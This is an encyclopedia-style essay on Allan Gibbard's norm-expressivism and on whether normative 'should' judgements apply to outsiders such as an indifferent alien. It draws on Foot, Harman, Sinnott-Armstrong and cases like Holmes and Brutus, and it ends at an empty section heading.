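# Norm-expressivism and whether "should" applies to agents outside any shared normative community

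## What is asked when we ask whether an outsider should do something

Norm-expressivism is a theory in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral and other normative claims mean and what, if anything, makes them correct. The American philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed it in 1990. On his account, to judge that someone ought to do something is to accept norms that call for doing it, not to describe a fact. In 2003 he recast the idea in terms of plans. A normative judgement is any judgement about what someone ought to, or has reason to, do, think or feel. "You ought to see a doctor" expresses one, and so does "you ought to keep your promise".

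People mostly make judgements about what other people should do, and they can argue with those people. The harder case is an outsider, an agent that shares neither norms nor normative discussion with those who judge it.

Suppose that a being from another planet lands in a valley and begins to dam the river, because it wants a lake for some purpose of its own. A town lies in the way. The being is intelligent, it knows that the townspeople will drown, and it does not care. Someone watching from the hillside says, "It ought not to flood the town." Hardly anyone would find the remark difficult to understand, yet there are four separate things to ask about it:

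1. What is the speaker's judgement? It might be a belief about how things are, or a practical attitude such as accepting a rule against drowning people.
2. Does the judgement apply to the being, or has the speaker stretched a word that makes sense only among people who have something in common?
3. Does the being have a reason to comply?
4. Could the being make such a judgement itself, about its own conduct or anyone else's?

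Whether "should" applies to an outsider is a separate question from whether the outsider has a reason to comply, though the two are easily confused. The British philosopher Philippa Foot gave the best-known argument for separating them. Her *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative* distinguishes two uses of "should". One gives advice that depends on what the other person wants, as in "You should apply by Friday if you want the job." If the person no longer wants the job, the speaker has to withdraw the advice. The other use, found in club rules and etiquette, does not depend on what the person wants. Suppose a club secretary tells a member that he should not bring ladies into the smoking room, but the member is resigning tomorrow and would enjoy the scandal. The secretary has nothing to withdraw, because the rule still covers the member, yet it is hard to see how the rule gives him any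 reason to obey it.

Foot then poses a dilemma for anyone who thinks that the moral "should" necessarily gives reasons. Either people can create reasons for action by inventing silly rules and attaching a "should" to them, or a "should" can apply to someone without giving him a reason. If it can, the defender of morality must explain why the moral "should" is different. The drowning of a town may still give every agent a reason to hold back, but the dilemma rules out inferring that reason merely from the fact that the word applies. Gilbert Harman, another American philosopher, resists separating the moral "should" from reasons. In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, he suggests that if Martians really had no reason to spare human beings, it would not be true that they morally ought to.

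Whether the being can itself judge what ought to be done is another question. It might have a rich practice of telling its fellows what they ought to do, yet consider human towns as little as people usually consider anthills when they plan.

### Senses of "should"

"Should" and "ought" have several uses, and we use them to tell an agent how to act only some of the time. Harman (2015), in *Una defensa del relativismo moral*, the Spanish edition of a paper from 1975, separates four uses, which the valley example can illustrate. A watcher who has timed the being's progress says that it should reach the gorge by noon. This is the "should" of expectation. An engineer says that it should build the dam at the gorge, where the banks are close together. This is the "should" of rationality, which picks out the sensible means to the being's end, and the engineer may hope that the being does not think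 of it. A third person says that towns ought not to end up under water, which evaluates a state of affairs. A fourth says that the being ought not to flood the towns. Only this last use is what Harman counts as the moral "ought" of action, which relates an agent to something the agent might do.

Someone who doubts that the being is a fit subject for moral instruction can still use the "ought" that evaluates states of affairs. They can say that the flood ought not to happen, meaning that it would be terrible, but they are then no longer talking about the being. Harman reports Thomas Nagel's observation that we would not say a hurricane ought not to have killed fifty people merely because the deaths were terrible. We might say so if we thought the authorities should have had an evacuation plan. When people use "ought" of an event, they are often thinking of an agent behind it.

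"Should" can also concern function. Someone who says "The alarm should ring at seven" is describing what the alarm is for and how its owner has set it. If it stays silent, it is faulty, but nobody thinks it ignored a reason to ring. Only the owner, who wants to wake up, has a reason to do anything, such as replace the clock. A good way to tell these uses of "should" apart is to look at how the speaker responds when the expected thing does not happen. If the train does not come, the person who predicted it checks the timetable again. If the alarm does not ring, the owner has it repaired. If the being floods the town, the speaker on the hillside condemns what it did, rather than concluding that he misjudged the evidence or that the being needs repair.

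Finlay (2021) argues in *Oughts and Ends* that these uses of "ought" share a single meaning. He takes the predictive "ought" as basic and explains it in terms of probability. On his account, an instrumental "ought" is a predictive one with "in order that" attached, so the engineer's remark is about what is likely, supposing that the being gets its lake. He extends the account to categorical uses. If Finlay is right, the list above distinguishes contexts rather than meanings. It would still matter which use a speaker had in mind, since a prediction about the being and a demand on it call for different replies.

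### Reasons, and the "ought" that settles the matter

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an agent's doing something, whether or not it moves the agent. A motivating reason is a consideration that in fact moves an agent to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for her to introduce it, and may also be her motivating reason. A corrupt Chancellor's motivating reason might be that the tax will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, but this does not count in favour of her introducing the tax as Chancellor.

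In the valley, the being's motivating reason is that it wants a lake. Philosophers dispute whether the drowning of the townspeople is a normative reason for it to stop. Those who tie reasons to desires will say that it depends on what the being wants. The fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for Ronnie to go because he likes to dance, but it is no reason for someone who hates dancing. On that view, a being wholly indifferent to human life has no reason to spare the town unless doing so serves some other aim. Those who tie reasons to what is good or valuable can say that the being has a reason to stop even if it does not care about the townspeople. Others hold that "counts in favour of" cannot be explained in more basic terms, so they can say either that the being has a reason to stop or that it does not.

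Reasons can conflict. If a joke is funny, that is a reason to tell it, and if it will embarrass someone, that is a reason not to. If the embarrassment outweighs the fun, one ought not to tell it; if neither reason outweighs the other, one may tell it but need not. The "ought" here is the all-things-considered "ought", which takes every consideration into account and settles what to do. It is wider than the moral "ought", which rests on moral considerations alone. Someone can therefore grant that the being morally ought to spare the town and still ask whether it ought to, all things considered. For humans, this is the old question of whether everyone has good reason to do what morality requires.

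Foot doubts that the wider "should" means anything. She accepts a moral "should" and a "should" of etiquette, but says nobody has been able to explain to her an "ought" that is "free floating and unsubscripted". The natural reply starts from deliberation. *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024) describes practical reason as the capacity to resolve, through reflection, the question of what one is to do. A woman torn between a promise and her career may know exactly what morality requires and what prudence advises, and still have to answer that question. Foot anticipates this reply and objects that if "ought" merely voices a decision, we already have the words "I've decided". Her objection is fair when people are deciding for themselves, but it has less force in the valley. The speaker on the hillside cannot decide anything for the being, yet seems to be saying something about what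 the being is to do, and an expressivist has to explain what that is.

What an agent ought to do can depend on whether we count facts the agent doesn't know. In an example of Judith Thomson's, switching on your hall light will, by a freak coincidence, badly burn your neighbour. Given all the facts, you ought to leave the switch alone, but given only what you know, you may flip it. A being that took the town for an odd rock formation would be in the same position. Its ignorance would affect whether to blame it, but not whether the drownings counted against what it did. On the more common usage, normative reasons are facts, so the drownings could count against the act even if the being didn't know about them.

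### What the speaker's judgement might be

Cognitivists hold that moral sentences express beliefs, which can be true or false. Error theorists are cognitivists who think that all moral sentences are false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, non-cognitivists deny both that moral sentences have truth conditions in any robust sense and that the states of mind they express are beliefs. Most non-cognitivists now hold weaker versions of both denials, and many extend them from morality to normative judgement in general. Expressivists are non-cognitivists who hold that normative sentences get their meaning from the practical states of mind they express, not from facts they describe.

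Expressivists use "express" in a technical sense that contrasts with "report". A person who says "I dislike this play" reports a dislike, and the report is true or false, while a person who boos expresses the same dislike without reporting anything. If "it ought not to flood the town" only reported that human beings disapprove of flooding towns, the being from another planet could agree and carry on building. Expressivists want to say that a being who did this would have missed the point of the remark.

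Emotivism is an older form of this view. Its best-known proponents, A. J. Ayer and C. L. Stevenson, thought that moral words serve mainly to express feeling and perhaps also to stir up similar feeling in others, though Stevenson allowed them some descriptive meaning too. Emotivists can easily explain how we could condemn the being, since people can vent their feelings at anything, including a river in flood. But this is a doubtful advantage, because unless emotivists can say what is special about moral disapproval, condemning the being is much the same as cursing the river.

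Other non-cognitivists compared moral judgements to commands. Rudolf Carnap read "killing is evil" as "do not kill", and concluded that there could be no such thing as moral knowledge or moral error. R. M. Hare also compared moral judgements to commands, but rejected that conclusion. For Hare, someone who calls an act wrong issues a universal prescription against every relevantly similar act, at any time and place and by any agent, including the speaker. Accepting one moral judgement therefore commits a person to others like it, and moral arguments can appeal to those commitments. Because it is universal, Hare's "ought" covers the being from another planet. His theory leaves open whether prescribing to an agent with no inclination to listen achieves anything, and the same question arises for Gibbard's theory.

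### Four ways of standing to a norm

People who ask whether our norms "apply" to an outsider may have any of several relations in mind.

The least demanding reading is that others can judge the agent by the norm. Foot grants that indifference to a norm doesn't exempt anyone from this judgment. A man can avoid being a bad husband by never marrying, or a bad carpenter by never taking up carpentry, but "dishonest" and "unjust" can still apply to him whether or not he cares about honesty or justice. She sees no difference from etiquette here either, since "rude" can apply to people who despise manners.

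Responding to a norm takes more than reliably conforming to it. In ordinary thinking, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* describes it, persons can act in accordance with rules, whereas mere things behave only in accord with laws or perhaps habits. Sellars, a twentieth-century American philosopher, thought the same gap separates a thermometer from someone who knows the temperature. Both are reliable, and we can judge the accuracy of both, but only the person can treat a reading as a reason and ask whether it is a good one. In his late work he allowed for cases in between. An animal can go from seeing smoke to expecting fire without having any general principle about smoke in mind, while a human being can state the principle and question it. Responding to norms may well come in degrees, then, and an outsider could have some of the abilities it requires but not others.

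An agent is accountable under a norm when others can fittingly blame it for breaking the norm. Gibbard offers one way to spell this out. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view, an action is blameworthy if it would be rational for the agent to feel guilty about it and for others to resent the agent for it. A small child who has learned not to hit is responding to a norm, well before anyone holds her fully accountable for breaking it.

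Moral consideration is what others owe a creature when its interests count, for its own sake, in deciding what they ought to do. Most people think they owe it to a newborn baby, who doesn't respond to norms and isn't responsible for anything. So when the townspeople ask whether they may kill the being to save themselves, they are asking what they owe it. They can't settle that only by deciding whether it is guilty or understands "ought".

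Outsiders differ in which of these relations is in doubt. A person from an isolated society may never have met the norms by which strangers judge her, but she is human, and she and the strangers could learn to talk. A being from another planet may be intelligent and able to plan, yet share no concern with us from which a conversation could start. With a collective, it is uncertain whether the collective itself accepts any norms, even if every official involved shares the speaker's. People still readily ask why the United Nations should intervene in a crisis, or say that a nation-state ought to honour a treaty. A machine has makers and users, so the "should" of function nearly always applies, as when someone complains of a fault by saying "the program should have saved the file". Someone who says that a machine should not have done something may mean only that it was faulty, or may mean that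 it had a choice and a reason to choose differently.

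## Gibbard in 1990: judging as accepting norms

Gibbard set out his first full account of normative thought in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). He wanted to explain such thought as part of the natural world. Philosophers who think we grasp moral truths by intuition have to explain how evolved animals acquired that ability, and Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, finds it hard to see how beings like us could have it. So he starts by asking what a person is doing when she judges an act rational, rather than what makes the act rational.

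Gibbard holds that to call an act rational is to express one's acceptance of norms that permit it. "Rational" here means roughly "makes sense", and it applies to beliefs and feelings as well as to acts. A norm is a rule, which Gibbard usually states as an imperative. Each of us accepts a system of norms that forbid, require or permit, and a ranking determines which norm prevails when they conflict. If the system permits only one of the acts open to an agent, anyone who accepts the system will say that the agent ought to do that act, all things considered.

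Someone who says "One should think before taking revenge" is expressing her acceptance of norms, not telling us which norms she accepts, just as someone who boos a play isn't making a report. The revenge example comes from Eriksson's (1995) Swedish review of the book.

In the valley, then, the speaker who says that the being ought not to flood the town expresses her acceptance of norms that forbid drowning people to make a lake. The analysis doesn't mention the norms that the being accepts. Whether the judgement covers the being depends on the speaker's norms, and a norm against drowning people can cover anyone able to drown them. Gibbard complicates the definition later in the book to handle people who are unsure of the facts and sentences that mention a norm only in an "if" clause, but the speaker's norms are still the ones that matter.

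In *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism* (1993), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asks why a normative judgement couldn't both express a special state of mind and state a fact. Gibbard argues that anyone who treats "rational" as a description misses its chief point, which is endorsement. That argument doesn't rule out a mixed theory, on which the word both describes and endorses, so Gibbard needs another, which he gives in a lecture, *Evolving Moral Knowledge* (2009). He argues that "I must go" can't simply describe my plans, since you could agree that I plan to go but deny that I must. If it describes something that empirical science can't study, he is puzzled why the universe should contain such a thing and how he could have learned about it. This is a reason to look for an explanation without such properties, but it doesn't prove that there are none.

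### Guilt, anger and moral wrongness

Gibbard analyzes the moral "wrong" in terms of blame. On his account, an agent is to blame for an act when it would be rational for him to feel guilty and for others to be angry at him. An act is wrong if the agent would be to blame for it, supposing he was responsible for what he did. So someone who thinks it was wrong of Tom to read his sister's diary accepts norms on which it makes sense for Tom to feel guilty and for his sister to be angry.

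This is morality in a narrow sense. Stephen Darwall (2022), in *A Gibbardian Account of (Narrow) Moral Concepts*, connects it with accountability, which includes holding ourselves to what morality requires. A being from another planet might have no emotion much like guilt. The speaker on the hillside could still accept norms on which her own anger makes sense, but it is hard to see what response she would be calling for in the being. The all-things-considered "ought" is easier to extend to such a creature because it doesn't involve guilt.

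Sinnott-Armstrong doubts that Gibbard can say what guilt is without circularity. People differ in how guilt feels and in how their bodies react to it. If guilt is feeling bad because you believe you did wrong, then explaining guilt requires the idea of moral wrongness, which Gibbard wanted to explain by means of guilt. Gibbard saw this problem, and he also thinks that people can have a feeling without the matching judgement, since I can be angry with you while thinking that you acted as you should. He therefore identifies guilt by its typical causes and effects. People typically feel it because of certain kinds of things they have done, it shows in a guilty look, and it moves them to apologise and make amends. An observer can find out which kinds of acts these are by looking at the central cases in which people in a given culture think someone is at fault.

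Sinnott-Armstrong replies that moral vegetarians feel guilty after eating meat, although their culture doesn't treat this as a central case of fault and they have nobody to apologise to. Where he grew up, putting the fork on the wrong side of the plate was also a standard example of a fault. We can leave it out of the definition of guilt only if we already know that it is a fault of etiquette and not of morality. Gibbard can handle the vegetarians fairly well, because he allows the word "guilt" to stretch to feelings that resemble the central cases. The fork is harder for him, because he could say that misplacing it causes embarrassment and not guilt, but this presupposes that we can already tell the two feelings apart.

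Another of Sinnott-Armstrong's objections bears on whether the being in the valley has a reason to stop. Suppose I accept norms on which it is rational to steal your car and also rational to feel guilty afterwards. On Gibbard's analysis, I can consistently think the theft is both wrong and rational. Guilt is then like a parking fee, and I may steal as long as I pay it. But people who really believe that stealing is wrong don't think they may steal as long as they feel guilty later.

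By 2009 Gibbard had changed his analysis, following a proposal by the philosopher Howard Nye. On the new version, an act is wrong if a person considering it ought to feel a guilt-tinged aversion to it. This aversion comes before the act and motivates the person not to do it. Nye (2022), in *Morality and the Bearing of Apt Feelings on Wise Choices*, argues that if it is fitting to be motivated to do something, there is a reason to do it, and that morality requires an act only when the reasons to feel obliged to do it are conclusive. If he is right, anyone who judges that the being morally must spare the town is committed to judging that it has conclusive reason to do so. That would answer Foot's dilemma for morality, though not for the rules of a club. But on an expressivist view, saying that the being has this reason is another normative judgement, not a prediction that the being will care.

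### What it is to accept a norm

Gibbard defines accepting a norm as whatever state of mind produces both a tendency to avow the norm in discussion and a tendency to be governed by it. People often discuss situations they aren't in, such as a neighbour's quarrel or a famine that hasn't yet happened. Gibbard calls it normative discussion when they work out together what to do, think or feel in such a situation. Someone who accepts a norm is disposed to avow it in these discussions when she isn't censoring herself and others expect her to be consistent. The norm also tends to govern her. Gibbard uses "normative governance" to mean the influence these discussions have on what people do, think and feel when they meet a similar situation themselves.

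Sinnott-Armstrong illustrates the idea with famine relief. If we discuss it and conclude that we ought to contribute, and this moves us to contribute when the next famine comes, a norm has governed us. A woman who smokes out of habit isn't governed in this way, and she need not accept any norm that permits smoking.

A norm can also have a hold on someone who doesn't accept it, or who accepts weightier norms against it. Gibbard's example is the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. Many volunteers went on to the end despite their own distress. On Gibbard's reading, such a volunteer gives most weight to norms that forbid him to cooperate and thinks it makes no sense to go on, but he continues because he is in the grip of norms about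 cooperating with the person in charge.

According to Jonathan Birch, in an abstract published in Utrecht University's *The Descent of Moral Sentiment* (2016), Gibbard thought that accepting a norm depends on language and is unique to humans, whereas dogs can also be in the grip of a norm. Birch thinks that being in the grip of a norm covers a wide range of cases, from bare tendencies to act to much more sophisticated ways of guiding action. It may therefore be hard to draw a line between a well-trained dog and a person of settled habits. However, a being from another planet that argued with its fellows about what to do, and acted on the conclusions, would meet Gibbard's definition of accepting a norm even if it never talked with a human.

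Sinnott-Armstrong's main objection is that the definition faces a dilemma. Suppose I discuss tax evasion and conclude that I am morally required to report my betting income. If I am sure nobody will catch me and I won't feel guilty, I may have no motivation to report it. If accepting a norm always involves being governed by it, Gibbard has to deny that I accept the norm I have just argued for. If avowal is enough, the account is no longer distinctively expressivist, since a philosopher who thinks normative judgements are ordinary beliefs can agree that people tend to avow what they believe. Avowal is also an unreliable sign of acceptance, since students often defend extreme libertarianism uninhibitedly in a seminar just to see whether they can do it consistently.

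Gibbard's 2009 lecture contains an answer, although he does not address it to Sinnott-Armstrong. He discusses someone who firmly believes she must call her doctor this instant about a biopsy, but doesn't call out of dread. In 1990 he had suggested that people have a "normative control system" that appetite, embarrassment or dread can overwhelm, and in the lecture he finds support for this in psychological theories on which two kinds of process control behaviour. We identify the state of acceptance by how that system typically works, so a person can accept a norm and break it. In the tax case, my conclusion that I must report the income belongs to a system that normally affects what I do, even if it has no effect this time.

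Sinnott-Armstrong had already considered such a reading. He objected that philosophers who treat normative judgements as beliefs could equally say that these beliefs usually cause avowal and motivation. Gibbard concedes that his opponents can describe what these states do in the same way he does, but replies that they must also explain what the beliefs are about. A state of mind might have all the usual causes and effects of a belief and still have no intelligible content, whereas everyone can understand what it is to plan to do something. If this reply works, the idea of planning supports expressivism more than the link with motivation does, and Gibbard put planning at the centre of his theory in 2003.

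Simon Blackburn, the philosopher who coined the term "quasi-realism", shares Gibbard's expressivism but doubts that normative governance needs a distinct mental state. In *Assessing Feelings* (2022), he notes that we sometimes wonder whether our emotions are justified, but says we worry in the same way about many reactions that aren't strictly normative. He thinks that social creatures' self-consciousness about their reactions, together with the ordinary feelings David Hume described, explains what Gibbard wanted to explain.

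Gibbard's case for a separate system rests largely on conflicts like the one in Milgram's laboratory, but these don't settle whether there is one. A volunteer's deference to the experimenter might simply outweigh his sympathy for the victim, and two ordinary motives would then explain what he does. But the volunteer also has an opinion about which motive he should follow, and he could defend it in discussion, which favours Gibbard. Blackburn would say that self-conscious social beings can do this without a separate system. The speaker in the valley can judge the being on either view, since neither philosopher requires it to share her feelings.

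### Norms that help people live together

Gibbard thinks people evolved the capacity to accept norms because it helped their ancestors coordinate. In *Communities of Judgment* (1989), he starts from how much humans talk. Chimpanzees can learn a little sign language, but those that have learned it have nothing to say to each other. He thinks much of human talk settles and adjusts the terms on which people cooperate and restrain themselves, partly by aligning their feelings, which tend to lead to action.

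Suppose two hunters regularly kill large animals together. If each feels entitled to the bigger share, they will sooner or later fight. They can avoid the fight if they have talked beforehand about how hunters ought to divide a kill, and the talk affects what each later does and resents. Anger and guilt are coordinated in a similar way. Anger leads to punishment, and guilt placates anger by moving the offender to make amends. David Baggett explains in *Summary of John Hare's God's Call (Part 8)* that, on Gibbard's view, the process that produced these emotions is beneficent but not benevolent, because the emotions do us good although nobody designed them to.

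Natural selection explains only part of this. Gibbard points out that Norwegians inherit an ability to learn a language, but they speak Norwegian because the people around them do. He thinks morals work in much the same way, which is why headhunters can grow up thinking it glorious to kill people for their heads.

Gibbard says that his story in the 1989 paper is speculative and that some of it is no doubt wrong. Later research makes parts of it more plausible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, people typically become motivated to enforce the norms they adopt, and the resulting punishment and blame help keep a community's arrangements stable. This fits Gibbard's account of what norms do, but a capacity that stabilises communities today may have first spread for some other reason.

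The story seems to raise a problem for judgements about outsiders. If people accept norms because doing so helps them get along with those they talk to, "should" may seem to have no use when the agent isn't part of the conversation. The being in the valley won't adjust its feelings to the speaker's, and her avowals can't coordinate anything between them. One might conclude that her "ought" no longer serves a purpose, or that it never applied to anyone outside her community.

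That conclusion confuses a claim about the history of a mental capacity with a claim about the content of rules. The historical claim is that people acquired the capacity to accept norms by living and talking in communities. It is a separate claim that the norms they came to accept apply only to members. People may have learned arithmetic by counting pebbles and sheep, but they can use it to count stars. Similarly, a person who learned from her neighbours not to drown people may have learned a rule about neighbours or a rule about people in general, and we find out which by looking at what the rule forbids. The coordination story requires a community for the person who judges, but not for the person being judged.

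Gibbard judges people who can take no part in the discussion. In *Concepts of Concepts as Normative* (2009), he says that our evidence warrants belief in natural selection, but that Hume's would not have. By then he explained such judgements in terms of plans. Hume died in 1776, so nobody can be trying to coordinate with him. But Hume is only a partial test, because he shared many of our norms about evidence, while the being in the valley may share none of our norms about killing.

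### Claiming authority over outsiders

So far the account allows the speaker to apply her norms to anyone. Gibbard thinks that in doing so she does more than tell us about herself. When she calls an act rational, she claims the backing of considerations that in some sense "compel acceptance" of what she says. In conversation, she also demands that her hearers accept it.

I might accept a norm against drinking alcohol without thinking that others must accept it. Gibbard calls this an existential commitment, and he uses higher-order norms, which are norms about which norms to accept, to distinguish it from a requirement of rationality. If I treat the norm against drinking as a requirement of rationality, I also accept a higher-order norm that requires people to accept it. If it is only an existential commitment, my higher-order norms permit me to accept it but also permit at least one incompatible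 alternative.

Sinnott-Armstrong objects that this leads to a regress. I could accept a norm against volunteering for any war, together with a second norm that requires everyone to accept the first, and still regard the second norm as optional. To rule this out, I would need a third norm requiring everyone to accept the second, and the same question would arise about the third. Those who think an independent reality determines whether a normative judgement is correct face no such regress. Gibbard might say that the speaker doesn't need an endless list of norms, only a disposition to reject the alternatives at whatever level someone raises them. That would explain a stubborn conviction that the being must not drown people. It is less clear whether it captures everything people mean by calling a judgement objective.

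It is also not obvious why a speaker who expects no reply should care about being consistent. In 1990 Gibbard gave a practical answer. Everyone needs the benefits of normative discussion, and a person whose normative claims conflict risks dropping out of it because others stop taking her claims seriously. Sinnott-Armstrong points out that inconsistency often has no such effect. People go on talking to inconsistent bosses and friends, and some politicians seem to benefit from being inconsistent. He is right that something is wrong with inconsistent views even when nobody notices them. Gibbard's practical answer is even weaker in the valley case, because the speaker has no standing with the being to lose. She could still lose standing with the townspeople, who will notice if she condemns the dam and then defends a human engineer who floods somebody else's valley.

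A speaker can back a demand for acceptance in different ways. Sometimes she only helps her hearer see what follows from things he already accepts, as Socrates did. Sometimes the hearer's own norms tell him to trust her, perhaps because she has more experience. In other cases she asks for a more basic trust, which nothing he already accepts requires him to give. Gibbard argues that nobody can do without some of this basic trust. We all rely on our past normative judgements, which other people helped to form. If I thought their influence worthless, I would have reason to doubt my own views too. So I should give other people's judgements some weight, and I can ask them to do the same for mine.

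This argument doesn't work when the other party had no part in forming one's outlook. The being and the speaker had no part in each other's upbringing, so neither can argue from trust in itself to trust in the other. The speaker is left with what Gibbard calls parochial judgement, in which she claims authority only over some limited group. The norm itself can still apply to everyone: she can hold that nobody may drown a town for the sake of a lake, and condemn the being for doing it, without claiming that the being has to take her word for it.

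On this view, the speaker can claim authority over people outside her group when something other than the disagreement makes them worse placed to judge. Perhaps they don't know what the dam will do, or they have never thought about the people downstream, or greed has distorted their thinking. A visitor arguing with headhunters might have much to appeal to, since headhunters know what it is to lose a child and have norms against killing some people. But an outsider might know all the facts, be entirely consistent, and have no concern from which an argument could begin. The speaker may still think it is mistaken, but if her sole reason for calling it a bad judge is that it rejects her norms, she can only treat it as beyond persuasion.

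In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings*, Gibbard also asks how we should cope when we disagree fundamentally with whole communities. People have some choice about their communities of judgement, meaning the people with whom they keep up normative discussion. A small group of like-minded people will agree more easily but will have more outsiders to live with. Where agreement on fundamentals fails, the parties may settle for accommodation. Gibbard's discussion of accommodation draws heavily on John Rawls, the American political philosopher who looked for principles of justice that people with very different views of life could share. The townspeople might get even less from the being, such as a bargain in which they show it a better gorge in an empty valley and it leaves theirs alone. It could keep the bargain only to get its lake, and the townspeople could go on thinking that it ought to have spared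 them anyway.

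## Gibbard in 2003: judging as planning for another's situation

In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Gibbard still treats a normative judgement as a practical state of mind, but he now describes that state as planning rather than accepting norms. On this view, to judge that an act is the thing to do in a situation is to plan to do it if one is in that situation. If Joe thinks that the thing to do in a burning theatre is to walk to the nearest exit, he has a contingency plan for burning theatres. People can make such plans for situations they never expect to face.

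This version of the theory, plan-expressivism, keeps norms. Schroeter and Schroeter (2005), in *Is Gibbard a Realist?*, note that Gibbard treats simple plans as the elements of a system of norms. Someone who accepts a norm against reading other people's letters has, in effect, a plan for every occasion when they could read one.

Gibbard has to stretch the word "plan" to cover feelings, and admits this sounds artificial. In his example, you take a piece of cake I was hoping for and I feel a flash of resentment. I then reflect that you had as much right to it as I did, and the resentment may fade. I didn't choose to stop resenting you, but Gibbard thinks my judgement worked much like a plan not to resent you.

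### What remains to settle once the facts are in

Gibbard takes his main argument from G. E. Moore, the British philosopher who argued in 1903 that "good" doesn't mean the same as any description of the natural world. Two characters from *Thinking How to Live* can illustrate it. The goddess Hera plans, for every situation, to get the most pleasure for herself, while Zeus always plans for glory. Suppose they agree exactly how much pleasure and glory Zeus would get from starting a war. Hera says starting it is not the thing for him to do, and Zeus says it is. If "the thing to do" meant "what brings the agent most pleasure", Zeus would be misusing the words, because he admits that he would enjoy himself more at home. But he understands Hera and has no fact left to learn, and they still disagree about whether to start the war.

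The same happens if you replace pleasure with any other natural property. You can grant that an act would make you rich, or help your species survive, and still wonder whether to do it. Gibbard concludes that you are wondering what to do, and that you answer that question by planning.

The argument is about what words mean, so it doesn't rule out that the thing to do is always the pleasant thing. People could wonder whether water was H2O even though it was. The argument also doesn't rule out Moore's conclusion that goodness is a property outside the natural world. But Moore faces a similar question. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that even if there are facts about what we ought to do and we know many of them, knowing these facts wouldn't settle what to do. This is awkward for realists, but it doesn't establish Gibbard's view, because a realist can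 answer that "ought" states a fact and that deciding what to do is another matter.

Schroeter and Schroeter object that Gibbard's own proposal fails the test he applies to others. A smoker can think that the thing to do is to quit and still not plan to quit, so it seems that one can grant that an act is the thing to do and leave open whether one plans to do it. Gibbard could reply, as he does about the woman who dreads calling her doctor, that the smoker's usual control has failed this time. This reply works for a smoker overcome by a craving, but less well for one who calmly orders a month's supply while agreeing that he ought to quit, since he seems to have a plan to smoke. Gibbard has to say either that this smoker doesn't fully mean what he says or that part of him plans to quit, which makes "plan" a more technical term than it first seemed.

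### Holmes and Mrs Hudson

It is fairly easy to believe that "I should leave" expresses a plan. Judgements about other people are harder to understand this way, because nobody can make another person's decision for her. Suppose Sherlock Holmes's landlady, Mrs Hudson, has heard an intruder upstairs, and Holmes concludes that she should slip out and fetch a constable. On Gibbard's account, Holmes is planning to slip out and fetch a constable if he is in her situation.

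Holmes has to plan for Mrs Hudson's whole situation, including her strength and her knowledge. She is unarmed and doesn't know whether there is one man upstairs or three. Holmes himself would go upstairs with a revolver, but if he leaves out any of her circumstances, or assumes his own boxing and nerve, he has planned for the wrong case.

Her situation also includes her outlook, perhaps a belief that a landlady must confront trespassers herself. Holmes should take this belief into account, since it may affect how she would feel about running away, but he doesn't have to share it. Gibbard explains why in his 2009 lecture on meaning, where he considers what Pierre, who speaks only French, ought to believe. To answer, I imagine that I am about to become Pierre, with all his characteristics, and I decide now, in my own terms, what to believe once I am him. Similarly, Holmes uses his own standards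 to plan for a situation in which he would have hers.

### Brutus and Caesar

On the Ides of March in 44 BC, conspirators waited in the Senate to kill Julius Caesar, who was thinking of staying at home. In Plutarch's *Life of Caesar*, Decimus Brutus Albinus, not the more famous Marcus Brutus, persuades him to go. He tells Caesar that the senators are ready to declare him king of the provinces outside Italy, and asks what his enemies will say if he sends the senators away until his wife Calpurnia has better dreams. Then he takes Caesar by the hand and leads him out.

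Brutus could have thought all along that Caesar ought to stay at home. On Gibbard's account, he would then plan to heed the warnings and stay indoors if he is Caesar, and to fetch Caesar if he is Brutus. Caesar can't both stay at home and go to the Senate, but the two plans are consistent because nobody will ever be both men. Shea explains in *Why Plan-Expressivists Can't Pick up the Moral Slack* that a conditional plan counts as carried out when its condition doesn't hold, so Brutus doesn't violate his plan for being Caesar by dragging Caesar to his death.

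This is why the theory suits agent-relative reasons. An agent-relative reason is a reason for one agent to do something, but not for others to help bring it about. A chess player can see that her opponent ought to move his bishop and hope that he doesn't notice. Brutus can treat the danger to Caesar's life as a reason for Caesar to stay at home, but not as a reason for himself to keep Caesar there. If "Caesar ought to stay at home" expressed a wish that Caesar stay at home, Brutus would have conflicting wishes, because he wants Caesar to go out.

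Ayars, also an expressivist, rejects this result in *Deciding for Others*. For Gibbard, to judge that Mary should leave is to plan to leave if one turns out to be Mary. Ayars thinks it is to decide that Mary leave. She holds that decisions about different people must be jointly achievable, and she uses this to argue that practical reasons are essentially public and that egoism is incoherent. On her view, Brutus can't coherently think both that Caesar ought to stay at home and that he himself ought to bring Caesar to the Senate.

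Shea gives a more ordinary case against Ayars. Bob has promised to visit his great-aunt in a nursing home that allows her one visitor a weekend, but he has booked a luxury holiday instead. His sister Ann thinks, "Bob should visit, but he won't, so I should." Ann is surely right to keep thinking that Bob should visit, even though they can't both visit. Gibbard can say that Ann has one plan for being Bob and another for being Ann.

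Gibbard's theory has more trouble with a second case from Shea, in which both "shoulds" concern the same person. Claire should drive to the hospital to see her sick uncle, but she always ends up at the spa next door, so she should stay at home and phone him. Some philosophers accept both judgements, but nobody can consistently plan, for Claire's exact situation, both to drive and to stay at home. Shea objects that Gibbard's theory of what "should" means therefore favours one side in a dispute about what people should do.

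The speaker in the valley may face the same problem. She may think that the being ought to leave, and also that, since it won't, it ought to dam the empty valley to the north. Gibbard could treat the second judgement as a plan for a different situation, in which one has already ruled out leaving. But Shea will say that the being ought to leave even in a situation in which it isn't going to. People make such pairs of judgements about friends and neighbours too, so the problem gives no special reason to doubt that "should" applies to outsiders.

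### Disagreement in plan

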